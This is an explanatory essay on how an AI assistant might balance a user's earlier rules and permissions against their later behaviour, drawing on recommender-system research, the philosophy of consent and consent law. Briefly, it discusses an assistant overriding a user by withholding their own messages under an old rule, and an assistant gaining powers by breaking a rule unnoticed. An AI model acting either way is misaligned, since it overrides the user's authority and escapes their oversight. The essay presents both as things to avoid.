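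The user may have expected to finish work by nine and keep misjudging how long it takes, rather than giving in to temptation. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (2020) compares these two explanations for putting things off, present bias (giving too much weight to immediate costs and rewards) and excessive optimism about future demands on one's time. They predict different responses to information about past choices. The experiment ruled out present bias as the only cause, and the results were consistent with optimism.

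This suggests a simple test for the late-message rule. One morning, the assistant could tell the user that they asked for work messages on 12 of the last 20 workday evenings. A user who underestimated their workload would learn something and might move the rule to 10 p.m. A user who made the rule because they know they can't resist checking would be less surprised, and might keep it or ask for a stricter one.

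#### Coming back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose looking at whether people return. Their reasoning is that a visit that was useful will keep bringing someone back, while one that was only tempting will have a brief effect. They model the rate at which a user visits a platform as follows:

Visit rate = μ + the sum, over all earlier visits, of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁*s*) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂*s*))

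Here μ is the user's ordinary visit rate and *s* is the time since an earlier visit. The α₁ term is the boost from content that appealed to the impulsive self, and the α₂ term is the boost from content useful to the reflective self. The key assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulsive boost fades faster. If the impulsive boost halved every six hours and the useful boost every five days, less than 1% of the first and about 76% of the second would remain after two days. A visit two days later would therefore depend much more on how useful the earlier content was.

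Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if their model is right and some mild conditions hold, the content and timing of past visits are enough to separate the two effects. They also recover both effects from synthetic data. Their method avoids the problem in the earlier example, where visits were the same length despite very different levels of welfare, because it uses content and timing instead of length.

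The assumption about fading is the weak point, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. In the screen-time experiment, three weeks of lower use still had an effect more than three weeks after the payments stopped. A habit can evidently last for weeks, so someone who returns often may be doing so out of habit rather than because they benefit.

Return visits may also depend more on engagement than they appear to. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that users typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. The comparison is observational, so heavy users may just have longer sessions and shorter gaps between them. The paper also reports that saving items and engaging deeply with them predicted long-term use better than large amounts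 of shallow browsing. However, people can keep using a product even when they wish they could quit.

Going back to checking work messages is even weaker evidence that a user has changed their mind, because their employer may expect it. A user who checks every night for a year could be ambitious, worried about losing their job, or unable to stop.

### Which self should the assistant serve?

Even a perfect test for temptation would not settle what the assistant should do. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, but they adopt this perspective without arguing for it. Anwar and colleagues treat enrichment as whatever the user really wants to achieve, without describing the user's inner selves. This may be a stated preference, a long-term benefit or something else.

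Researchers still use models with two competing systems. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with a habitual and a planning system. The researchers paired a recommender module that encourages use with one that discourages long sessions, and this reduced addiction-like behavior. But they had decided in advance which of the simulated user's states were healthy. Nobody has made that decision about reading work messages at 10:30 p.m., which may be the better choice for a nurse arranging cover for a sick colleague.

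A user's earlier rule doesn't necessarily reflect what they want better than their later behavior does. At 10:30 the user knows things they didn't know when they made the rule, such as that a client has just threatened to leave. They may have made the rule in a hurry, out of guilt after a bad week, or because a setup screen suggested it. People also choose rules for an ideal version of themselves. One co-author of a paper by Anwar and colleagues ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. The original choice was sincere, but it didn't predict what they would want to watch on an ordinary evening.

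Even people who know that they need restraint often choose the wrong kind. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) describes an experiment with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. A bank offered half of them a savings account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty for missing them. Customers chose their own savings plan and penalty. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one, and 55% of these customers defaulted and lost about a day's wages. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account opened. Most customers either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan, a pattern that occasional bad luck would not produce.

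John concludes that many customers made a mistake when they signed up. That is a good reason not to enforce every rule just because the user wrote it, but a much weaker reason to trust the later behavior. The penalties may have been too small to overcome the customers' self-control problems, and John finds some support for this in the data. If so, the people who defaulted did want to save but had underestimated how much restraint they would need. The account also worked for others. Being offered it raised bank savings by an average of 429 pesos, while people without the offer saved 27 pesos.

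The strongest argument for honoring the earlier choice is that a self-binding rule is useless if the first request to break it always succeeds. Some patients face the same problem and sign directives meant to bind them during a later illness. But a user who sets the rule "no work messages after 9 p.m." has not said that the assistant should refuse if they later ask for them. An assistant that withholds an adult's own messages because of that rule may be claiming authority the user never gave it. A user who wants to be refused can say so when they make the rule, and can also say what counts as an emergency.

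Describing the dispute as earlier self against later self is also slightly misleading, because the user can reconsider the rule the morning after the request, when they are calm again. If they keep it then, knowing how often they have broken it, the rule no longer depends on a decision they made months ago. Many participants in the screen-time experiment were in roughly this position, since they could change their limits on any day and mostly kept them. There is much less reason to think a user still wants a rule they wrote once during setup and never looked at again.

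Phone Dashboard gave neither a participant's earlier self nor their later self complete control. Participants could loosen any limit, but only from the next day, and most could still get more time that evening, usually after a wait. An assistant could likewise wait until morning to make any change to the late-message rule, whether or not it grants tonight's request.

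## How do recommender systems weigh stated wishes against engagement?

Online platforms have dealt with this conflict for years. People follow accounts, subscribe to channels and press "not interested", then watch things that don't match those choices. A *recommender system*, the software that picks and orders what each person sees, has to use both the stated choices and the viewing behavior. Most platforms convert what they know about a user into numbers and add them up. This is a reasonable way to choose the next video, but high enough predicted engagement can outweigh almost anything the user has asked for.

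### How a ranking score adds up

Platforms have far too many posts to rank all of them for every user. A typical system first removes illegal material and selects a set of candidates, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) explains, and then ranks the candidates by score. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe how the scoring works, drawing on a workshop of 18 people who represented seven major platforms and several research institutions. The core of the score is usually a weighted sum:

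Score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

Most of the predictions are probabilities, such as the chance that a user will click on an item. The company sets the weights, often after testing different values on groups of users. A real system may have hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

Suppose a platform is choosing between two videos and uses only three predictions.

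| Prediction | Weight | Celebrity gossip | Science video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user clicks | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| The user watches to the end | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The user would say it was worth their time | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| **Score** | | **0.80** | **0.70** |

The gossip video comes first, although the user would probably not call it worth watching. If the company doubled the weight on the survey answer to 1, the gossip video would score 0.90 and the science video 1.05, so the science video would come first even though the user's wishes and habits had not changed.

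When a user subscribes to the science channel, the platform might add the channel's new videos to the candidates or raise their scores. Cunningham and colleagues class following and subscribing as "user controls", settings that affect which items appear and how high. But they also list following an account among the "high-intent" engagements that tend to be most valuable for keeping people on a platform. So a platform can treat the same act as both an instruction and a sign of interest.

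The platform has a similar choice with "not interested". It can use the button as a filter, which removes certain items whatever their scores, or as evidence, as Facebook did when it trained a model on posts that people dismissed and added its predictions of dislike to the ranking. If predicted dislike took 0.05 off the gossip video's score in the example, the video would still come first. A user who expected a filter would reasonably think the button was broken.

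### Why an unwatched show counts for little

Many systems get no ratings or instructions and have to work from behavior. Hu, Koren and Volinsky faced this problem when they built the television recommender described in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). For each user and show, they recorded one number for the user's apparent preference and another for how much confidence to place in it.

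Let *r* be the number of times the user has watched the show in full, so that watching 70% of it once gives an *r* of 0.7. The preference is 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is:

Confidence = 1 + α*r*

The constant α sets how quickly confidence grows, and Hu and colleagues got good results with a value of 40.

| What the user did | *r* | Preference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
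| Never watched it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Watched 70% of it | 0.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Watched it once | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Watched it twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |

The system describes each user and each show with a list of numbers, and combines the two lists to predict the preference. It then adjusts the lists to make the following total as small as possible, along with a penalty that keeps the numbers from fitting the data too closely:

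Total error = the sum, over all users and shows, of confidence × (preference − prediction)²

In Hu and colleagues' system, an error about a show the user has watched once counts 41 times as much as an equally large error about one they have never watched. The researchers give unwatched shows so little weight because people miss shows for many reasons, such as not knowing a show was on or being out. They still include unwatched shows because the system would otherwise have only positive evidence.

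Watching isn't perfect evidence either, since the viewer may have fallen asleep in front of the television. A larger *r* doesn't mean that someone likes a show more, because a person may watch their favorite film once and a fairly good series every week. Repeated viewing only makes it less likely that the first time was an accident.

A user may not know about a show they haven't watched, but they almost certainly know about the unopened news briefing, because they asked for it and get a notification each morning. That removes one of the main reasons for treating non-use as weak evidence, though others remain.

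The formula also cannot represent a user who stops reading. If the user read thirty briefings in the spring, *r* is 30 and the confidence that they like the briefing is 1,201. Five weeks of unopened briefings leave both numbers unchanged, because *r* counts only what the user consumed. A developer could make old reading count for less over time, but would then have to decide how fast, which is much the same as deciding how soon to conclude that the user has lost interest.

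The formula also omits the user's original request. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, describe POPROX, a daily email newsletter of Associated Press stories that they run for research. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics and can change the ratings at any time. The team found no published news-recommendation research that used such declared interests, so they built one ranking from the topics and another from clicks, and merged them. They say that the right blend is "not straightforward". Few standard accuracy measures capture whether a system follows what its users asked for, so the team relies largely on looking over the recommendations.

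### Few people use the controls

Platforms depend on engagement partly because they have far more data on it than on stated wishes. At most of the platforms represented in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following. Facebook found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

Low use of a setting does not show that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the "like" counts on posts when they had to turn the feature on, but 35% left it on when hiding was the default. The default apparently decided the matter for about a third of users, so we can't tell from either figure alone how many people wanted the counts hidden. But inertia doesn't explain everything. The second figure implies that about 65% switched the counts back on,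 so people can find a setting when they care enough about it.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have found that when people do use negative controls, such as dismissing or downvoting a post, these can be as useful as likes and shares for predicting an item's quality or how people will answer a survey about it. When Facebook added its predictions of dislike to the ranking, the survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" became 8–10% less common. However, the people who use controls are not a random sample, and some report or block posts to hurt an opponent.

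Surveys avoid that problem because a platform can ask randomly chosen users questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. They can ask about only a tiny share of what people see, so they train a model on the answers to predict the answers for the rest.

These predictions are much weaker than real answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its models' predictions and what people said, though it could sometimes do better. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. If people said yes to half of all items, well-calibrated predictions would typically fall between 40% and 60%, and few would be as far apart as the 0.20 and 0.70 in the earlier example. With predictions of 0.40 for the gossip and 0.60 for the science video, the science video would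 rank higher only if the survey weight exceeded 1.75, compared with 0.7 before. So engagement can still decide most of the ranking even when a platform sincerely includes users' opinions in the score.

Stated preferences also depend partly on the survey question. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" It would therefore be a mistake to assume that stated preferences show what users really want and that behavior distorts it.

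### Does "not interested" work?

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published an unusually large test of whether YouTube follows its users' instructions (Ricks and McCrosky, *Does This Button Work?*, 2022). For the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what YouTube recommended to them, more than 567 million videos in all.

For most volunteers, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The button's function was randomly assigned. In four groups, it sent YouTube one of the site's own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In a fifth group, it was a placebo that sent nothing. Since people in all five groups pressed a button with the same label, any difference in what they saw afterwards should come from YouTube's response to the signal.

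From December 2021 to June 2022, Mozilla collected data on 6,147 people who rejected a total of 30,314 videos. The researchers paired each rejected video with the recommendations that followed it, and 24 research assistants judged whether the two videos were too similar in about 44,000 of these pairs. A horror compilation that followed a rejected horror compilation, for example, was a "bad recommendation". Mozilla then calculated how many bad recommendations each signal had prevented, compared with the placebo.

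| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs that the assistants judged, most of which Mozilla had selected to cover a wide range of likely similarity. Across all pairs, a machine-learning model estimated the placebo group's rate of bad recommendations at about 2.3%, so unwanted videos were a small part of what people saw even when YouTube received no signal.

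Mozilla notes that the two stronger signals resemble instructions, while "dislike" and "not interested" sound more like opinions. This would fit a system that uses instructions to filter out videos and counts opinions as one more term in a video's score, but the researchers could not see how YouTube used either kind. Even "Don't recommend channel", the clearest instruction, did not always work. After people rejected a video, about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group came from the same channel. "Don't recommend channel" reduced this to about 0.1%, when a user would expect zero. Mozilla could not rule out that some people had gone back and watched the channel again, but it doubts that this explains every case.

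YouTube objected in a statement that 9to5Google published. It said that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work.

Much of this dispute is about what a user means by pressing the button. Someone who rejects one horror compilation may be tired of horror or may have disliked only that video. Mozilla counted every similar recommendation as a failure, although it acknowledges that one press may not justify suppressing a topic forever and that people's later viewing may justify showing it again. If YouTube is right that "not interested" was never meant to cover a whole topic, the 11% figure is less damning than it looks. But YouTube presents these buttons as the way to manage recommendations, and users can't find out how much each one covers. YouTube's objection also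 doesn't explain why a channel should keep appearing after a user has asked not to see it.

The extension also showed that people give instructions more often when it is easier to do so. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. Excluding a few very heavy users of the controls, people with the button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for people without it.

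### Twitter's ranking and its users' opinions

While Mozilla's audit tested what happens after a user complains, a study of Twitter (now X) tested whether users wanted what the ranking had chosen for them in the first place. The researchers had to allow for users' standing choices about which accounts to follow, since a feed may be full of angry posts simply because the user followed angry people.

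In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The other held the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, which matches their explicit choices about as closely as a platform can. Participants saw the tweets from both feeds in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

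The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. People also did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked. The ranking was still a success when judged by behavior. Cunningham and colleagues cite data from a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016, and who saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

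This is good evidence that the ranking did more than reflect the user's choices about whom to follow. It does not prove that the survey answers were right and the clicks wrong, because people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy a political fight. But the two-self model from the previous section also predicts more engagement without more satisfaction.

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed of the tweets each person said they valued most. It was less angry, partisan and hostile, but it may have given people more posts that agreed with their existing views. This lends some support to YouTube's worry about echo chambers, at least for political content. A platform might have good reasons not to give people exactly what they say they want, but it should tell them when it doesn't.

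In a more recent audit of the same platform, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American users with how strongly the ranking promoted them. They reached a related conclusion, tracing the mismatch between the feed and users' stated values to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately would reproduce the mismatch.

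### Putting a written request into the score

The controls in these audits are crude. Nobody can use a "not interested" button to ask for respectful posts by people they disagree with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a way for users to write such a request in ordinary language and have it change their recommendations at once. It adds one term to the usual score:

New score = ordinary score + *w* × *v*

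Here *v* is the user's predicted satisfaction with the item, given what they asked for, and *w* is the weight on the request.

Calculating *v* is the difficult part. A large language model could judge whether each item fits a request, but running one on billions of items for every request would be too expensive. Carroll and colleagues instead had a language model make 220,000 judgments of films against invented requests, then trained smaller models to imitate those judgments. One smaller model turns a request into a list of numbers, another does the same for each film ahead of time, and multiplying the two lists together gives *v*. The system therefore runs only one model, once, for each new request. For the request "Movies with a green ogre", the top two results were *Shrek 2* and *Shrek*.

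In a simulation, the researchers picked pairs of users from a public database of film ratings and tried to make the first user's recommendations resemble the second's. A language model acted as a user who kept rewording the request. Ordinary filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap, and adding written requests closed 30% to 45% of what was left.

They also tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters and written requests.

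| Measure | Filters only | With written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control over recommendations (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last, so people got more control without engaging any less. But the participants were film enthusiasts choosing what to watch from a list, with eight minutes to spare, so they were already in a reflective mood. The result might be different for people scrolling through short videos late at night.

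The system also gave the request a very high weight. It ranked the films once by the ordinary score and once by the request, then blended the two rankings with *w* set to 0.995. If the remaining 0.005 went to the ordinary ranking, a film would have to rise 199 places in that ranking to make up for falling one place in the request ranking. Such a high weight makes sense for a person who has just typed what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could tune the weight or let users do it.

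It is less clear that the method suits a lasting rule. The researchers' examples include "Never recommend me war movies" and a request to see no political content after 8 p.m., which is close to the rule about work messages. In a weighted sum, "never" means only that an item loses points, so a popular enough war film could still appear. The researchers mention strict thresholds as an alternative. The study was too short for anyone's request to go out of date, so it doesn't show what a system should do when someone who banned war films in January starts searching for them in June.

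### What young adults chose for a feed

Written requests help only if people can say what they want, and a small study of news feeds suggests that they often can. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each they would like in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but had not engaged with them any more than with low-quality ones.

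The study cannot be used to estimate how common this gap is, because the researchers left out the four people who showed none so they could interview people who did. Their definition was also easy to meet. A participant had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or less, but splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each only 1.25. Someone with no strong views who tapped on a single partisan post could qualify.

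The interviews are more informative. Twenty people each built a news feed for an imaginary user from a set of 15 posts, then compared it with the same posts ranked by their engagement on Facebook. The feeds they built resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying. Unlike the third feed in the Twitter study, these feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking. But the researchers had balanced the set of posts in advance, and the participants were choosing for somebody else. People may want balance more for others than for themselves.

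Four of the twenty participants built something close to the engagement ranking. Two did it on purpose, because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep its users. The other two wanted an educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they picked attention-grabbing posts by mistake. People can be sincere about what they want and still choose poorly when they lack the knowledge to carry it out. One participant warned that people's preferences change from day to day, so a system that asked only once would soon be wrong.

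### What carries over to an assistant

Choosing stories for the morning briefing is a ranking problem, and an assistant could solve it much as a feed does, by balancing the topics the user asked for against what they usually read. The assistant could also use Hu and colleagues' separation of preference from confidence to record that a user has probably lost interest in sports news, while giving that estimate low confidence.

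An assistant can ask the user whether to keep sending the briefing, whereas a platform has to guess what people think of billions of items, and its guesses may correlate only 0.2 with their real answers. An assistant might have a dozen standing choices to manage, all belonging to one person. It can ask about the briefing by name, and the reply is a new decision by the user as well as better evidence. It can also check whether "less of this" means one story, one source or a whole subject, which would clear up the kind of confusion that divided Mozilla and YouTube. But it can't ask often. Higley and colleagues kept their weekly surveys short, and still very few readers engaged with them.

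An assistant also takes actions, and a weighted sum is a poor way to decide which ones it may take. A bad recommendation usually wastes only a moment of the user's time, but an assistant can't take back an email it has sent. If "ask me before sending email" were one term in a score, a high enough predicted chance of approval would outweigh it, and the assistant would send the email without asking. A weighted sum would work even worse for the late-message rule. The work messages with the highest engagement scores are likely to be the ones the user finds hardest to ignore, so the score would let through the same messages that this self-binding rule was meant to stop.

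Rules and permissions therefore work better as filters. The assistant first checks what the user has allowed, then ranks only the remaining options. However, a filter doesn't weaken with time, so it can stay in force long after the user has stopped wanting it. With a rule like "ask me before sending email", a run of approvals might be a good reason to ask whether the user wants to change the rule, but it should hold until they answer.

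## What authority does an earlier consent keep?

An assistant that uses permissions as filters has to work out which ones are still in force. A user can end a permission by saying so, and might also end one through their behavior. Some people also try to make decisions that will hold even if they later object.

### What a permission covers

In an example from Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022), someone late for a flight asks to borrow a friend's car, and the friend agrees. This releases the borrower from a duty not to take the car. Taking it could still be wrong for another reason, such as leaving the friend's family without a car for days. Similarly, permission to send email removes one objection to sending a message, but the message may still be a bad idea.

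Permissions also have a scope, which people rarely spell out. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, imagines letting a friend stay in her summer home and asks whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. In the book under review, Dougherty argues that a permission covers an act if the evidence supports that reading, including any evidence the recipient had a duty to gather. Conventions and earlier dealings count as evidence, and how much is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. Public meaning matters more than private thoughts, so if the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while wrongly picturing a golden retriever, the guest may still bring a Labrador.

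Woodard objects that this approach requires so much weighing of evidence that it would settle few real disagreements. That is a serious problem after something has gone wrong, but an assistant can often ask the user beforehand. If a user has said "answer routine emails for me", the assistant can reasonably confirm a lunch, as it has many times before, but it should check with the user before turning down an invitation from their boss.

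### Can people withdraw consent without saying so?

In *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), Alexander, Hurd and Westen accept that a promise requires communication but argue that consent is only an attitude. If withdrawal works the same way, a user who silently decides that the assistant should stop reading their calendar has already withdrawn permission, and the assistant wrongs them every time it reads the calendar after that. On Dougherty's Behavioral View, the permission lasts until the user does something to show that they have changed their mind.

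Alexander supports the mental view with the example of Jane, who leaves a faulty lawn mower in her driveway and intends never to claim it again. Jim takes it, believing it is still hers. In Alexander's view, Jim has attempted theft but isn't a thief, because Jane's decision had already made the mower ownerless. Dougherty replies that the law usually requires both an intention to give something up and an act of doing so. He adds that people have more control over their property if they can change their minds before showing anyone their decision.

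Renzo takes a position between the two. A parent watching a security camera sees their estranged son about to take money from their car, and decides to let him have it. Renzo thinks the parent has consented, so the son has not stolen the money. But the son didn't know or care about the consent, so it is "defective" and he still owes his parent something, perhaps an apology. *Consent, uptake, and wronging* goes further than Dougherty and argues that nobody gains a permission until they have taken up the other person's consent.

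An assistant can't respond to a decision that a user has kept entirely private, so on any of these views it has to rely on behavior and needs a standard for how clear that behavior must be. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that the standard should be high for giving consent and low for withdrawing it. Touching someone's body without consent wrongs them, but holding back from something they had agreed to usually doesn't, so it is safer to stop when a withdrawal is unclear.

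Sun limits the argument to serious matters involving the body, and thinks consent about property may follow other rules. But the reasoning about risk applies wherever stopping does little harm. If a user keeps cancelling the assistant's calendar searches halfway through, the assistant should probably stop searching, even though the user has never told it not to read the calendar.

Silence is harder to interpret. Long silence may count against someone's claim to a forgotten scarf or an unread briefing, because a person who still wanted it would normally have acted by then. But a user who is happy for the assistant to access their calendar doesn't need to do anything to show it. We would expect months of silence about that permission whether or not they still approve.

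### Why a later refusal counts for more

People's right to take consent back is less obvious than it seems. In an example from Dougherty's *Fickle consent* (2013), Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear, then backs out on the day. Piercing the ear would be wrong, even though the friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and later regrets backing out.

Respect for Alfred's autonomy doesn't explain this, because the earlier decision was his too. People are held to their promises, and nobody thinks this stops them from governing their own lives. Dougherty instead compares two rules a society might follow. Under one, a present refusal overrides earlier consent, and under the other, consent is final once given, like a promise.

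Each rule can achieve some of what the other does. If consent were final, people could add "but only if I still want it on the day". Under the rule we have, which lets people withdraw consent, Alfred could promise not to back out, or agree to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does. So the choice between the rules depends on which mistakes are worse. Dougherty imagines Antonio, who is deeply in love and gives his boyfriend permission to enter his home at any time. If consent were final, Antonio could never take that permission back, even after the two became bitter enemies. That seems worse than sometimes missing out on an arrangement because we couldn't bind ourselves to it.

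The other reason is that it is usually easier to find out what someone wants now than to reconstruct what they agreed to earlier, because memories may differ and the original words may have been ambiguous. This reason carries less weight for an assistant, which can store the exact words of a permission. Dougherty makes an exception for contracts partly because their terms are clear, but he also points out that other people rely on contracts, as tenants rely on a lease. An assistant does not depend on access to a mailbox as a tenant depends on a home, and a user can grant access as rashly as Antonio did.

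Dougherty also considers a third rule that combines all of a person's past and present consents and refusals into an "overall consent". He doubts there is a well-defined way to do this, and thinks people would struggle to apply the result or predict how others would apply it. A combined total could still help an assistant estimate what a user wants, but not what the user has permitted.

#### When the later refusal may not count

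Dougherty's rule applies only if the person is in a fit state to refuse. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. If their song drives him mad, the crew may ignore his pleas to be untied.

In a harder version, from the philosopher Andy Egan, the song of the "Subtle Sirens" leaves Odysseus calm and rational but changes what he wants. He no longer cares about going home and would rather stay and listen. Dougherty thinks that keeping him tied up would amount to kidnapping. In a show of hands at a philosophy conference, 27 people disagreed with Dougherty and 10 agreed.

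A user who asks for work messages at 10:30 p.m. is more like the second Odysseus, because they are rational and their priorities have shifted for the evening. Someone who shares the majority's view might therefore favor the earlier rule. But Odysseus told his crew in advance to ignore him, which this user has not done.

Sun thinks even an explicit instruction is not enough when one person acts on another's body. In a video that went viral in 2013, a woman named Jessica stands on a cliff, attached to a rope swing, and begs her boyfriend not to push her, but he does. Sun thinks he wronged her, even though she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and was glad afterward that he did.

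One of Sun's reasons is that people can't know enough about their future selves to give consent that they can never withdraw. Someone might know everything about a dress and still be in no position to promise to wear it, unaltered, in a year. The other is that consent protects a person's experience of their own body as well as their considered plans, and that experience matters even when fear has overwhelmed their judgment. Both reasons are weak when only a delayed work message is at stake, so a user who clearly asks an assistant to be strict with them can reasonably expect it to be.

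### What the law counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action (Article 4(11)). Silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent (Recital 32). People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it (Article 7(3)).

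Withdrawing consent affects only future use of the data. *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes an employer that stopped using a woman's image but could not recall the materials already in circulation. A company can also keep using the data after consent is withdrawn if it has another legal basis. This exception could apply to an assistant, whose provider may be able to process some data without relying on consent because the processing is necessary for a service the user requested.

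Under the GDPR, inactivity does not count as withdrawal, and consent has no fixed expiry date. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines recommend refreshing consent at appropriate intervals, and advise that the original consent is no longer valid if the use of the data changes considerably. So an unused permission can remain legally valid for a long time, but a provider can't treat it as permission for something new.

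#### When conduct changes a contract

US commercial law gives more weight to what people do. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states have adopted with some variations, governs sales and other business transactions. Its section 1-303, reproduced in full in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), covers cases where the parties' conduct does not match their written terms. A court should first try to read the two as consistent. If it can't reasonably do so, the express terms prevail. But repeated conduct can also show that a party has waived a term or that the parties have modified it.

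The law firm Benesch says that a buyer who keeps accepting late deliveries and higher prices without objecting may later have trouble insisting on the original terms. The reason, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, is that the parties know best what they meant and their actions are the best indication of it.

Conduct counts this way only if the party who accepted it knew what the other was doing and had a chance to object. Even then, under section 2-209, a party can usually cancel a waiver for the future by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on the waiver and canceling it would be unjust. Changes must also be made in good faith. The comment in CALI's *Official Comments to Article 2* rules out extorting a modification without a legitimate commercial reason.

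These rules were written for business deals, but they lead to a clear answer about the user who approves every email. Each approval follows the written term, "ask me before sending email", so even five hundred approvals don't waive it. A waiver would be plausible only if the assistant had been sending emails without asking, and the user had known and let it continue. One reason to be careful about borrowing this part of the law is that an assistant shouldn't be able to gain new powers by breaking a rule and waiting to see whether anyone complains.

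The assistant delivers the briefing every morning, and the user sees the notification and doesn't object. Under the same analysis, if a court treated this like a commercial contract, the user's silence would look more like acceptance of the deliveries than a request to stop them, even though the briefings go unread.

#### Reminders and easy exits

Subscription law addresses the same problem but gives little weight to a subscriber's silence. Mondaq, a legal news site, says the UK government is concerned that people stay subscribed because they forget, miss a renewal date or find it too hard to cancel. Earlier evidence on subscriptions showed that this inertia can be strong. The remedies address both of its likely causes, since reminders help people who have forgotten and easy cancellation helps people who have been putting it off.

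In Britain, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024) requires businesses to send subscribers reminder notices. The regime covers most consumer subscriptions that renew automatically, according to TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*. Lewis Silkin's *DMCC Bill and subscriptions* (2025) explains that it was on hold while the government prepared detailed regulations and guidance. The government has now set a start date of January 2027, earlier than the expected spring date, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Subscription reforms brought forward to January 2027* (2026).

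The US has had more trouble. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law required, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026).

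That left a 1973 rule that covers only "prenotification plans", in which a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, according to McDowell, VanDruff and colleagues' *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* (2026). The FTC restarted the rulemaking in March 2026 by asking for public comments, due by April 13, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). The click-to-cancel rule was still not in effect when Jones Day published *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) in May. Meanwhile, the FTC was bringing cases under its general consumer protection powers and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on online subscriptions.

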